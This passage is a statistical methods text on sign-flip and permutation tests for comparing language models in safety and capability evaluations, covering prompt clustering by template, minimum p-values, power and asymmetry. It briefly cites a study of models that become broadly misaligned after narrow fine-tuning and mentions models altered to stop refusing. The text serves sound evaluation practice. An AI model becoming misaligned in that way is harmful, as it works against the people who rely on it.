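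### False alarms with real model responses

Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, measured this kind of error on real responses. They studied market research in which a language model plays many shoppers, each with an age, a job and an income. Each shopper reads a message from a customer who wants to buy something and answers yes or no to whether they would also be interested. Helm and Priebe wrote 50 paraphrases of a message about buying sneakers, split them in half, and compared the halves as if they were different messages. Both halves paraphrase the same message, so any significant difference between them is a false alarm.

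One of the tests they tried was the sign test, which counts how many shoppers preferred each message. It treats the shoppers as independent, but they all read the same paraphrases, and a paraphrase that appeals to one tends to appeal to others. With 50 shoppers, 10 paraphrases of each message and 5 repeats, the test rejected at the 5% level in 31% to 71% of trials, depending on the model. (These figures exclude the smallest of the ten models, which always answered yes and so could never produce a difference.) With 10 shoppers, the range was 0% to 32%. The error rate grows with the number of units that share a paraphrase, just as the variance ratio grows with $n$.

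Helm and Priebe then averaged the differences over shoppers and flipped one sign per paraphrase. With 50 shoppers, this test rejected in 2% to 8% of trials, which is about the range expected with 200 trials per model if the true rate were 5%.

The study's formal explanation is less convincing than its experiment. Its statistical model gives both messages the same paraphrase effects, which would cancel as $\beta_k$ does above, so the sign test would be valid. In the experiment, the two halves contained different paraphrases, so the effects did not cancel. The study also compares two messages given to one model, whereas a safety evaluation would compare two models on one set of prompts. In both cases, the error is to flip units that share a source of variation as if they were independent.

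### What flipping whole clusters requires

The cluster-level test flips the signs of the cluster totals $D_k$, and it is exact if those totals are independent and sign-symmetric. It needs no estimate of $\rho$. The prompts within a cluster can depend on each other in any way, and the clusters can differ in size.

An average difference of zero does not imply that the differences are symmetric around zero, as the lopsided templates showed. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI systems that edit code, uses a sign-flip test on differences between tasks. It presents this as a test of the mean difference in a population of tasks, but assumes that the differences are symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis, which is a stronger condition than a mean of zero.

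Responses in an evaluation can often be clustered at several levels: by prompt, by template or by topic. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies models that become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task. Its main comparisons draw 50 responses to each of 8 standard questions. The paper uses the prompt cluster rather than the single response as its unit of inference, and reports both results where they differ. If several of the 8 questions were rewordings of one scenario, they would have to be grouped into one cluster.

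If differences are independent and symmetric prompt by prompt, their cluster totals are too. Flipping larger units than necessary therefore still gives a valid test, though usually a less powerful one, whereas flipping units that are too small can remove the guarantee of validity. So when it is unclear whether two templates are variations on one scenario, it is safer to treat them as one cluster.

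### Reading the two p-values

The p-value of 0.015 for the invented data supports a claim about the 200 prompts. If a team sampled fresh responses from A and B to the same prompts, it would have good reason to expect A to give more unsafe responses again. The p-value of 0.086 applies to new templates of the same kind, for which the evidence is weaker. A team choosing a model for deployment will usually care more about new templates, because users won't restrict themselves to the original eight.

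The decision to flip single prompts shouldn't rest on a preliminary check of whether the clusters matter. For these data, such a check would suggest that they matter little. A standard analysis of variance, which compares the spread between templates with the spread within them, estimates $\rho$ at 0.013 and the variance ratio at 1.3. Correcting for that ratio would raise the p-value only to about 0.03. The rest of the rise to 0.086 comes mainly from having only eight totals to flip.

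But eight templates are too few to estimate $\rho$ precisely. The 95% confidence interval from the same analysis, which assumes normally distributed effects, runs from zero to about 0.15, and at the upper end a prompt-level test at the 5% level would give false alarms 36% of the time. A preliminary check is least likely to detect an interaction when there are few clusters, which is when analysts are most tempted to flip individual prompts instead. How the evaluators built the prompts is a better guide to which unit to flip than a significance test for clustering, and they know it before they collect any responses.

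### Interaction in safety evaluations

This matters mainly because the difference between two models can vary from one kind of prompt to another. The two Apertus models, for example, reverse order between misinformation and cybercrime.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, estimated the model-by-benchmark interaction from the scores of five models on four safety benchmarks, using four scaffolds (the software and instructions that surround a model). The interaction accounted for about 58.8% of the total random variance in the scores. Gringras also projected how well a larger study, with 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds, would separate the models. The resulting coefficient was only 0.51, where 1 would mean that a model's relative standing did not depend on the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds.

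These figures are rough because they come from only five models and four benchmarks. In three alternative versions of the analysis, the projected coefficient ranged from zero to 0.58, and its interval included zero each time. The 58.8% also cannot be used as a value of $\rho$, for two reasons. It is a share of the variance in average scores, and averaging has already removed most of the noise in single responses. Two benchmarks also usually differ more than two templates from the same benchmark do.

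Rankings can also help detect interaction. If a harder set of prompts raised every model's unsafe-response rate by the same amount, the models' order would stay the same, so a change in order must come from interaction or sampling noise. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ranked 13 open models under combinations of five prompt sets and four scorers, where a scorer is the judging model together with its instructions and threshold. They left out a fifth scorer that marked nearly everything unsafe.

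The safest and least safe models hardly changed rank. Gemma-2-9B-IT stayed among the three safest, and two models that other developers had altered to stop them refusing stayed among the four least safe. In the middle, one model fine-tuned for finance moved by up to 9 places, and a medical model and another finance model moved by 6. Safety teams rarely need a statistical test to separate the extremes, so the interaction is largest among the mid-ranked models, where the choice of unit is likely to decide the result.

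How much the benchmarks disagreed also depended on the type of harm. The rank correlation between two benchmarks' orderings of the models averaged 0.84 for fraud and 0.29 for privacy. A model's rank on one benchmark's privacy prompts therefore only weakly predicts its rank on another's.

The conditions also changed the scorer, so only some of this movement comes from the prompts. Changing the scorer shifted a model's unsafe-response rate more than changing the prompt set did (median standard deviation of 15.5 versus 9.9 percentage points). Khan and Hadfield-Menell call that comparison suggestive, given their small sample. The scorers added no sampling noise, because they all judged the same stored responses.

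This evidence shows that interaction between models and prompts is common at the level of topics and whole benchmarks, but it doesn't show how large $\rho$ is for templates within one benchmark. The table of false-alarm rates suggests that an evaluator with many prompts per template could ignore $\rho$ only if it were very small.

### The choice of unit in two capability evaluations

Two recent studies of model capabilities rather than safety report tests on whole clusters. The choice between prompts and clusters makes almost no difference in one study but changes several conclusions in the other.

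In *FDE-Bench*, Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 136 tasks that required turning application code into a running system. The tasks fall into 14 scenario families of 3 to 18 tasks each, and tasks in a family share structure. To compare two models, Ding and colleagues flipped the signs of all the differences in a family together and enumerated all $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ sign patterns.

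Gemini-3.6-Flash solved 102 tasks and the smaller Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite solved 72. A gap at least that large, in either direction, appeared in 24 patterns, so the p-value is 0.0015. Claude-Sonnet-5 solved 99 tasks, three fewer than Gemini-3.6-Flash. A gap of at least three tasks in either direction appeared in 9,728 patterns, so the p-value for that comparison is 0.59.

Flipping single tasks would have led to the same two verdicts. The lead of three tasks over Claude-Sonnet-5 gives a task-level p-value of at least 0.25, however many tasks the two models disagreed on. The lead of 30 tasks over Flash-Lite gives a task-level p-value of at most about 0.001, because all seven models failed the same ten tasks, which limits how many tasks the two models could have disagreed on.

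In the same results, GPT-5.6-Terra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each solved 95 tasks, but GPT-5.6-Terra solved six more of the tasks that start from scratch, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved six more of those that start from a broken system. Each model attempted each task once, so some of this difference may be noise, but an interaction between model and task type with no average gap would produce this pattern.

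*When Should LLMs Reason?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of running the same model. In one, the model always reasoned step by step. In the other, a router used the start of each response to select whether the model should reason, answer directly or do something in between. The router saves computation, and the tests were meant to show whether it reduces accuracy.

Xia and colleagues used 23,061 questions from 15 benchmarks and tested the difference in accuracy in two ways. The question-level test was a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the questions with replacement. The benchmark-level test flipped the signs of the 15 benchmark differences in 10,000 random patterns. The differences below are the router's accuracy minus that of constant reasoning, in percentage points.

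| Model | Difference over all questions | p by question | Mean of 15 benchmark differences | p by benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | -1.32 | 0.001 | -0.88 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | -3.00 | 0.001 | -2.42 | 0.014 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | -0.81 | 0.001 | -0.38 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-4B | -3.94 | 0.001 | -4.01 | below 0.001 |

The router significantly reduces accuracy on all four models when the unit of analysis is the question, but on only two when it is the benchmark. The identical p-values in the question-level column are probably due to using 1,000 bootstrap samples, which is too few to measure much smaller p-values.

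The columns differ in weighting as well as in unit. Pooling all questions gives large benchmarks more weight, while the benchmark-level test weights all 15 equally, so the two tests estimate different quantities. For Llama-3.2-3B, part of the rise in p-value from 0.001 to 0.13 may come from the smaller difference. In a further comparison, on Llama-3.1-8B, the difference grew but the result still lost significance. The router there had an extra direct answer to fall back on, and the researchers used the answer key to choose between the two. This version beat constant reasoning by 1.93 points over all questions (p = 0.001) and by 2.63 points as a mean over benchmarks (p = 0.11).

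Even 15 may overstate the number of independent units. The benchmarks include the easy and challenging parts of ARC, a science test, and two parts of ContextHub, a logic test. If the router tends to help or harm both parts of a test together, each pair should flip as one, which would leave 13 signs.

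## How few clusters are too few

Merging two related clusters, such as the two parts of ARC, makes a sign-flip test safer but leaves one fewer sign to flip. If merging reduces the clusters from six to five, the test can no longer reject at the 5% level, however different the two models are.

### The smallest attainable p-value

A permutation p-value can't be zero, because the reference set includes the observed data. In a two-sided sign-flip test it can't be the share of a single member either, because every sign pattern has an opposite with a total of the same size. *Combining Clusters for the Approximate Randomization Test* (2025) accordingly counts at most $2^{K-1}$ distinct values of the statistic for $K$ clusters. The smallest attainable p-value is therefore

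$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{2^K} = 2^{1-K}.$$

The test reaches this value only when all $K$ differences have the same sign. Clusters on which the models tie don't count towards $K$, so six clusters with one tie have the same limit as five with none. Ties are likely when unsafe responses are rare, since both models may give none on some templates.

When the analyst shuffles labels between groups of $a$ and $b$ models, there are $\binom{a+b}{a}$ ways to divide them. If the groups are equal in size, swapping them only reverses the sign of the difference, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is two divided by the number of divisions. With three models in each group, that is $2/20 = 0.10$.

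When the groups are unequal in size, swapping them doesn't produce another valid division. With three models against four, for example, a swap would put four models in the group of three. If a wide gap separates the two groups' scores, none of the other 35 possible divisions has as large an absolute difference as the observed one, and the p-value is $1/35 = 0.029$. If the seven scores are evenly spaced, the opposite extreme ties with the observed one and the p-value is $2/35 = 0.057$. An analyst who doubles the smaller one-sided p-value, as *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters* (2019) does, can't get below 0.057 with any data. When one model is compared with a group of others, even the lower of the two limits, one over the number of divisions, reaches 0.05 only if there are at least 19 others.

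| Design | Size of reference set | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign flips, 5 clusters | 32 | 0.0625 |
| Sign flips, 6 clusters | 64 | 0.031 |
| Sign flips, 8 clusters | 256 | 0.0078 |
| Sign flips, 10 clusters | 1,024 | 0.0020 |
| Labels, 3 against 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| Labels, 3 against 4 | 35 | 0.029 (0.057 if doubled) |
| Labels, 4 against 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| Labels, 5 against 5 | 252 | 0.0079 |

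The label rows assume that shuffling the models is valid, which is a separate question. Drawing 10,000 random rearrangements doesn't lower any of these limits, because the draws only repeat the same few possible rearrangements.

Merging two clusters into one doubles the smallest p-value that a sign-flip test can give. If the 11 environments of Järviniemi and colleagues counted as separate clusters, a comparison of two models could give a p-value as low as 0.001. If they were grouped into about six settings, the p-value could not be lower than 0.031.

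### Power with six clusters

A two-sided test needs at least six clusters at the 5% level and five at the 10% level. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) give these minimums in *Inference with few treated units*, a survey of methods for economic studies in which only a few units receive a treatment.

Six templates is the minimum for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and with six the test can reject only if all the differences are positive or all are negative. Five per cent of the 64 sign patterns is 3.2, and the patterns come in pairs, so only two can lead to rejection. If a single template goes the other way, even by one response, the p-value is at least $4/64 = 0.0625$.

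Suppose each cluster independently has a probability $q$ of favouring the same model. The power is then

$$q^6 + (1-q)^6.$$

For $q = 0.9$ this is 53%, and for $q = 0.8$ it is 26%. To reach the usual target of 80% power, $q$ would have to be about 0.96. In the invented data, A was less safe than B on six of the eight templates. If the same 75% held for new templates, an evaluation with six of them would detect the difference 18% of the time.

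Part of this loss occurs because the permutation test does not assume a particular distribution for the differences. If they were normally distributed with $q = 0.9$, a t-test on six of them would have about 70% power.

A seventh cluster helps more than the limit alone suggests. The test then rejects for up to 6 of the 128 sign patterns, so it can still reject when either the smallest or the second-smallest difference has the wrong sign. With seven or eight clusters, a test that only counts signs still requires them all to agree, so its power at $q = 0.9$ falls from 53% with six clusters to 43% with eight, before rising to 77% with nine.

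With five clusters or fewer, the power is zero, so the test always returns "no significant difference" and that result is no evidence of safety. Some recent papers report such cases properly. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), which studies errors in an AI agent's notes to itself, gives no p-values for the several experiments it ran with only three random seeds, because a two-sided sign test on three seeds can't produce a p-value below 0.25. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) marks comparisons with too few seeds as "undetermined" rather than as failures.

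### Why more prompts can't replace more templates

The number of prompts per template, $n$, does not appear in $p_{\min}$. More prompts can still raise power by making each template's difference more reliable, but only up to a point. The average difference on one template has mean $\theta$ and variance $\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2/n$. If it is normally distributed, the chance that the template favours the model with the higher overall rate is

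$$q = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta}{\sqrt{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. As $n$ grows, $q$ rises towards $\Phi(\theta/\sigma_g)$ and stops there.

In this example, the true gap averages 9 percentage points and varies across templates with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the variance of a single difference is 0.25, as before. With six templates of 25 prompts, $q$ is 0.74 and the power is 16%. With 1,000 prompts per template, $q$ is 0.81 and the power is 29%. An unlimited number of prompts would raise the power to just under 30%. Spreading the original 150 prompts over 30 templates, five per template, would raise it to roughly 50%.

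Medical researchers face the same limit in trials that randomise whole clinics or villages. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* considers trials with five clusters in each arm and a treatment effect of half a standard deviation. If the correlation between members of a cluster exceeds 0.079, these trials cannot reach 80% power, however large the clusters are.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much more a language model's score varies when an evaluation draws its problems from only a few templates. On GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that makes many variants of each school mathematics problem, the standard deviation of a small model's score was 2.65 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates and 9.24 points with 100 problems from 10 templates. These are scores of one model, so the increase for a paired difference could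 be much smaller.

The precision lost to clustering also depends heavily on what the clusters are. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, Qiu found that an estimate from 40 tasks in two code repositories had 1.25 times the standard deviation of an estimate from 40 tasks chosen at random, which makes the 40 clustered tasks worth about 26 random ones. The public results of 10 earlier systems predicted this ratio to within 3% for a typical new system. A safety team with stored results from earlier models could decide how many templates to use in the same way, provided it estimates the variation from paired differences rather than single scores.

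### Several comparisons at once

Comparing every pair among four models takes six tests, and among six models fifteen. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests. Holm's procedure is less strict overall: it tests the smallest p-value at $0.05/m$, the next at $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first failure. Its first step is the same as Bonferroni's, so if no p-value can pass that step, no pair can be significant. For $m$ two-sided sign-flip tests at level $\alpha$, this requires

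$$2^{1-K} \le \frac{\alpha}{m}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad K \ge 1 + \log_2\frac{m}{\alpha}.$$

Testing six pairs requires a p-value of 0.0083 or less, which takes at least eight clusters. Testing fifteen pairs requires 0.0033 or less, which takes at least ten. These minimums again suffice only if all clusters agree. With eight clusters, a given pair passes the first step 43% of the time if $q = 0.9$ and 17% of the time if $q = 0.8$.

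*PerfArena* (2026), which ranks language models by the speed of the code they write, compares 78 pairs of models with Holm's correction. The paper notes that its tests, which resample the data instead of flipping signs, have little power in a competition with only 10 problems. A sign-flip test on 10 problems would have no power at Holm's first step, because its smallest possible p-value multiplied by 78 is 0.15. It would need at least 12 problems to have any power at that step.

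An overall test of whether any of the models differ is much less restricted by a small number of clusters. *PerfArena* also runs such a test, shuffling which model produced which solution within each cell of the data. Pitman's test for several treatments, applied to $M$ models and $K$ clusters, has $(M!)^K$ arrangements. Renaming the models in the same way in every cluster leaves an overall statistic unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is $(M!)^{1-K}$. For four models, this is 0.042 with two clusters and 0.0017 with three. The test requires all the models' scores within a cluster to be exchangeable under the null hypothesis, and a rejection doesn't identify which model is less safe.

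### Two papers close to the limit

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports p-values that appear to be lower than its design allows. The paper extracts a small set of "persona" directions inside a model, which encode what kind of person is speaking, in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code). It does the same for writing style and for topic, then measures how far the combined persona directions lie within the combined style or topic directions. The overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.182 with style and 0.097 with topic.

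To test whether the overlap with style is unusually low, the paper pools the four persona sets and the four style sets, relabels four of the eight as persona, and recomputes the overlap. The p-value is the share of relabellings with an overlap at or below the observed one. Eight sets can be split into four and four in 70 ways, so the paper puts the test's resolution at about 1 in 70, or 0.0143. It reports p-values of 0.0149 for style and 0.0089 for topic, and attributes the topic value, which is below that resolution, to random sampling of the 70 splits.

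But the overlap between two sets of directions is the same in either order, as the paper points out. Swapping the groups therefore leaves the statistic unchanged, so every split ties with its mirror image and the smallest possible p-value is $2/70 = 0.0286$. Making the test one-sided, so that only low overlap counts as evidence, doesn't lower this limit, because the mirror image has the same low overlap.

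The gap is too large to be sampling error. The paper reports using 10,000 draws for its permutation tests, which gives a standard error of 0.0017 around the limit of 0.0286, and the two reported values lie about 8 and 12 standard errors below that limit. Rounding is a likelier cause. Relabellings that should tie exactly with the observed split may differ from it in the last decimal place when the computer combines the sets in a different order, and the count then misses some of them. Listing all 70 splits once and treating nearly equal values as ties would settle whether rounding is the cause.

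The same appendix also reports a p-value of 0.0017, from comparing how strongly the four domains share persona directions with how strongly they share topic directions. Swapping the groups does change this comparison, but if it also uses splits of four and four, its p-value still can't go below $1/70$, or about 0.014.

With a smallest possible p-value of 0.0286, each overlap result could be significant at the 5% level by itself, but Holm's correction for the pair would raise the smaller p-value to at least 0.057. The paper's conclusion still holds because it rests on thresholds for the size of the overlap that the author fixed in advance, and the p-values are only supporting evidence.

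Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026), in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, correctly calculated the limits of their tests and designed the study around them. They tested whether the internal states of five models distinguish tasks that call for knowledge from tasks that call for reasoning. Their main test uses 16 school and university subjects, eight of each kind, and goes through all 12,870 ways to assign the labels. Swapping the two labels doesn't change the statistic, so the smallest possible p-value is $2/12{,}870 = 0.00016$. A classifier trained on the internal states passed their 1% threshold in all five models, with p-values from 0.0016 to 0.0042.

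Their smaller panels have five tasks of each kind, which allows 252 assignments and makes the smallest possible p-value 0.0079, the only possible value below 1%. In one of these panels, a measure of how far apart the two kinds of task lie gave p-values between 0.016 and 0.032 for the five models. The true labelling ranked second, third or fourth among 126 distinct splits for each model, and no result was significant. In a pilot with four tasks of each kind, the true labelling ranked first, which gives a p-value of 0.0286. Because no result in that design could have passed the 1% threshold, they treated the pilot as descriptive.

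They also tested shuffling individual examples to get around the limit. They split the 16 subjects alphabetically, a division that should have no meaning for a model. When examples from every subject appeared in both the training and test data and the shuffling ignored subjects, the p-value for one model was 0.0001. Holding out and shuffling whole subjects raised it to 0.23.

### What a team with too few clusters can do

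Adding clusters is the only remedy that provides more evidence. The others change what the team can conclude from the evidence it has, or how it reports the result. New clusters have to be new scenarios, not paraphrases of old ones, and the team should decide in advance how many to use. If it tests six clusters, adds two when the result isn't significant, and then tests all eight, it has two chances to reject the null hypothesis, and the false-alarm rate can reach 7%. Expanding from five or fewer clusters to a fixed larger number doesn't raise the false-alarm rate, because the first test could not have rejected the null hypothesis.

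If new scenarios are too expensive, the best way to use the existing ones is usually to choose a single comparison in advance. A team with four models and seven clusters can't draw conclusions about all six pairs, but it can test whether the model it plans to release is less safe than the one it would replace.

That question also has a natural direction, which makes a one-sided test reasonable. The smallest possible p-value is then $1/2^K$, so five clusters are enough for the 5% level. If all five differ in the predicted direction, the p-value is 0.031. At $q = 0.9$ the power is 59%. The team has to record the direction before it sees any results and treat a large difference in the other direction as no evidence. Choosing the direction afterwards doubles the false-alarm rate to 6.25%.

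Under Hoeffding's randomised rule, a two-sided test on five clusters at the 5% level rejects with probability 0.8 when all five differences have the same sign. Cai, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models*, recommend the non-randomised version, partly because simulations have found little difference between the two. That finding can't hold here, because the non-randomised version never rejects with five clusters. The objection to letting a random number decide a safety verdict still stands, and it is strongest in cases like this one, where every rejection depends on that number.

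A mid-p-value counts ties with the observed result at half weight. Five unanimous clusters then give 0.031 instead of 0.0625, and the eight invented templates give 0.066 instead of 0.086. The mid-p-value is easy to compute, but it doesn't guarantee that the false-alarm rate stays at or below the chosen level. A team that rejects on five unanimous clusters has a false-alarm rate of 6.25%, even though the mid-p-value is 0.031.

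The limit also applies when a report gives only a confidence interval. With five clusters, a 95% interval from the sign-flip test covers the whole number line, because the test can't reject any value. The range from the smallest to the largest cluster difference is a valid interval, but with 93.75% coverage. *The HulC* (2021) builds intervals this way from estimates on separate batches of data. It requires each estimate to be equally likely to fall above or below the true value, which is a weaker condition than symmetry. As *Focused median bias reduction* (2026) explains, the range of $B$ such estimates misses the true value with probability $2^{1-B}$, so 95% coverage requires at least six estimates.

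For a small evaluation, the 93.75% interval is often the most informative result to publish. If the invented evaluation had included only its first five templates, with differences of 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, the p-value would have been 0.0625, and the interval for how far A's unsafe-response rate exceeds B's would have been 8 to 24 percentage points.

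## When cluster differences are not symmetric or independent

The exact p-values and intervals for whole clusters assume that each cluster's difference is symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis and that the clusters' signs are independent. Either assumption can fail in a safety evaluation in ways that cannot be detected from the cluster differences.

### Unequal variances and unequal sizes

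The two assumptions require only that, whatever the sizes of the differences, their signs behave like independent tosses of a fair coin. One template's difference can be much noisier than another's, and the sizes can depend on each other, as they would if a strict scorer widened every gap at once.

Canay, Romano and Shaikh (2017), in *Randomization Tests under an Approximate Symmetry Assumption*, compared the sign-flip test with the t-test on simulated data from eight clusters. Four clusters had a standard deviation of 1, and the other four shared a value between 0.1 and 5. The randomised version of the sign-flip test rejected a true null hypothesis 5% of the time throughout. The t-test's rate fell well below 5% when the two standard deviations were far apart, which reduced its power against small effects.

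Clusters can also contain different numbers of prompts. The analyst then has to choose how to weight them, and the weights change what the evaluation estimates. Suppose A's unsafe-response rate is 10 points above B's on two templates with 100 prompts each, and 10 points below it on six templates with 10 prompts each. Across all 260 prompts, A gives 14 more unsafe responses than B, a gap of 5.4 points. Averaging the eight template differences gives a gap of -5 points, so B looks safer by the first method and A by the second. The algorithm Cai and colleagues describe multiplies each cluster's estimate by the square root of its size, and in this example the weighted sum is close to zero.

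The sign-flip test is exact with any of these weights if the analyst chooses them in advance and every difference is symmetric around zero regardless of cluster size. But the average over prompts and the average over templates can differ when a cluster's size is related to its difference, which statisticians call informative cluster size. *Inference on the marginal distribution of clustered data with informative cluster size* (2018) describes statistics that weight each observation by one over its cluster's size, so that every cluster counts equally. Equal weights suit most claims about new templates, because the number of prompts per template often depends only on how easy they were to write.

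### A rare failure that eight templates miss

Symmetry is harder to defend. Suppose model A is unsafe 90 points more often than B on one template in ten, and 10 points less often on the rest. The mean difference over the population of templates is

$$0.1 \times 90 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0,$$

so the average null is true. An evaluation with eight randomly chosen templates misses the bad kind with probability $0.9^8 = 43\%$. All eight differences are then -10, all the signs agree, and the sign-flip test gives its smallest possible p-value, 0.0078. The 95.3% confidence interval shrinks to the single value -10. An analyst would conclude that A is safer, and A is the model with the severe hidden failure.

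The test correctly rejected the hypothesis of symmetry around zero, because a difference of -10 is common and a difference of 10 never occurs. A is also safer on the typical template, since the median difference is -10. But it is a mistake to read the rejection as evidence about the mean.

Sampling noise barely changes the result. Suppose each template has 25 prompts. On ordinary templates, A never responds unsafely and B responds unsafely 10% of the time. On the bad kind, A responds unsafely 90% of the time and B never does. B occasionally gives no unsafe responses on an ordinary template, which produces a tie and removes a sign. The test still rejects at the 5% level in 42% of evaluations.

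A different statistic can't solve the problem either. In a second population, A is 10 points safer on every template, so all eight differences are always -10. The first population produces the same eight differences 43% of the time. A test with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% in the first population can therefore reject at most $0.05/0.43 = 12\%$ of the time when those differences occur. Its power in the second population, where A really is safer, is then also at most 12%. With eight templates, a useful test of the mean has to assume something about the unsampled templates.

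Even without symmetry, random flips give the sum the right variance on average if the mean is zero. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2025), in *Randomization Inference*, show that the test's false-alarm rate therefore approaches the stated level as the number of independent units grows. In this example, the rate approaches that level slowly and unevenly. It is 12% with 20 templates, 19% with 30 and still more than 11% with 50. It rises between 20 and 30 because with 30 templates the test also rejects when the sample contains just one template of the bad kind.

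Milder skew raises the false-alarm rate less. For the earlier lopsided templates, whose differences are -1 or 3, the rate in a sample of eight is 10%. In simulations for *Matching Estimators with Few Treated and Many Control Observations* (2019), a sign-change test also rejected a true null hypothesis only slightly too often, except when the distribution was extremely asymmetric.

Safety data may well be extremely asymmetric. Models trained to refuse harmful requests can have unsafe rates close to zero on most templates and fail badly on the few that get around the training. For example, Apertus-70B failed on every fill of some templates. Rates are also limited to between 0 and 100%, so if B is unsafe on 2% of prompts from every template, A's rate can be at most 2 points lower but up to 98 points higher. The differences can then average zero and still have a very long tail on one side only.

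### What more prompts per template can fix

Canay and colleagues developed a theory that seems at first to remove the need for symmetry. They consider a fixed number of clusters, each with a large number of observations. Let $\hat\theta_k$ be the estimate from cluster $k$, here the average difference over its $n$ prompts, and let $\theta$ be the true effect. If observations within a cluster are not too strongly dependent, a central limit theorem gives

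$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta_1 - \theta, \dots, \hat\theta_K - \theta) \;\to\; N\bigl(0, \text{diag}(\sigma_1^2, \dots, \sigma_K^2)\bigr)$$

as $n$ grows. The limit consists of $K$ independent normal variables. A normal variable with mean zero is symmetric, whatever its variance, so when $\theta = 0$ the sign-flip test is approximately valid, even with only a few clusters. Canay and colleagues call this approximate symmetry. They point out that normality is not essential, because any limit with independent and symmetric components will do.

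The theory is useful for graded outcomes, such as a harm score from 0 to 10. Most differences between two models' scores may be small and a few very large, so the distribution for single prompts is skewed. Averaging $n$ independent differences divides the skewness by $\sqrt{n}$. A skewness of 3 for a single prompt becomes 0.6 for an average over 25 prompts and 0.09 for an average over 1,000. The theory is less necessary for yes-or-no outcomes. A single difference can then only be 1, 0 or -1, and if its mean is zero, its distribution is already symmetric because 1 and -1 are equally likely.

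But the same $\theta$ appears in every component of the limit. All the clusters have to estimate the same effect, and an evaluation with a model-by-cluster interaction violates this condition. In the notation used earlier,

$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta_k - \theta) = \sqrt{n}\,g_k + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_{kj}.$$

The sum on the right approaches a normal distribution as $n$ grows, but the interaction $g_k$ does not average out, so $\sqrt{n}\,g_k$ grows without limit. In the example with the rare failure, adding prompts per template brings each estimate closer to 90 or -10, which reduces the noise but leaves the distribution skewed.

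Leung (2023), who studied clusters in social networks, notes that existing methods for a small number of clusters require the effect to be the same in each cluster. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) explains that a few clusters can't make up for a lack of symmetry because the variance between clusters can't be estimated consistently from the data.

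Alvarez and colleagues call variation in effects deterministic if each unit has its own fixed expected effect, and stochastic if the effect itself is random. Only stochastic variation adds to the variance of the estimated average. The interaction $g_k$ is deterministic if the claim is about the eight tested templates but stochastic if it is about new ones, in which case the sign-flip test needs the distribution of $g_k$ to be symmetric.

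### Studentising

Analysts often respond to doubts about a test by studentising the statistic, which means dividing it by its estimated standard error. This is valuable in some permutation tests, but it has no effect on the sign-flip test, however many clusters there are. Let $m(s)$ be the mean of the differences under sign pattern $s$, and let $V = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k D_k^2$. The studentised statistic is

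$$t(s) = \frac{\sqrt{K}\,|m(s)|}{\sqrt{V - m(s)^2}}.$$

Reversing a sign doesn't change the square of a difference, so $V$ is the same for all $2^K$ patterns. The statistic $t(s)$ therefore increases with $|m(s)|$ and ranks the patterns in the same order. Cai and colleagues used this to prove that the p-values and confidence intervals are identical with and without studentising.

### Clusters that share a source

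The other assumption, independence between clusters, fails when two clusters share something that affects the gap between the models. For example, two templates may paraphrase the same original request. If model A has a weakness on the original that model B lacks, A will probably have it on the paraphrases too.

Suppose eight templates consist of four originals and one paraphrase of each, and each paraphrase always gives the same difference as its original. If the four differences are equal in size and have random signs, all eight signs agree with probability $2/2^4 = 12.5\%$, and whenever they do, the test gives a p-value of 0.0078. Even one duplicated pair among eight otherwise independent templates doubles the probability that all eight signs agree, from 0.8% to 1.6%.

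Cai (2021), in *Some Finite Sample Properties of the Sign Test*, proved that positive correlation makes a test that counts signs reject a true null hypothesis too often, even if only two of the units are correlated. If the differences are normally distributed with mean zero and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the probability that all $K$ signs agree is

$$2\int \phi(z)\,\Phi\!\left(z\sqrt{\tfrac{\rho}{1-\rho}}\right)^{K} dz,$$

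where $\phi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. The table gives this probability for eight clusters. It also gives the false-alarm rate of a t-test, which behaves much like the sign-flip test on the sum when the differences are normal.

| Correlation between clusters | All eight signs agree | False-alarm rate of a 5% t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 2.8% | 13% |
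| 0.2 | 6.1% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 46% |

Overlapping topics cause a milder version of the same problem. A template about phishing emails belongs partly to both fraud and cybercrime, so it makes the two clusters dependent. The theory of approximate symmetry allows some of this dependence if it becomes negligible as the clusters grow.

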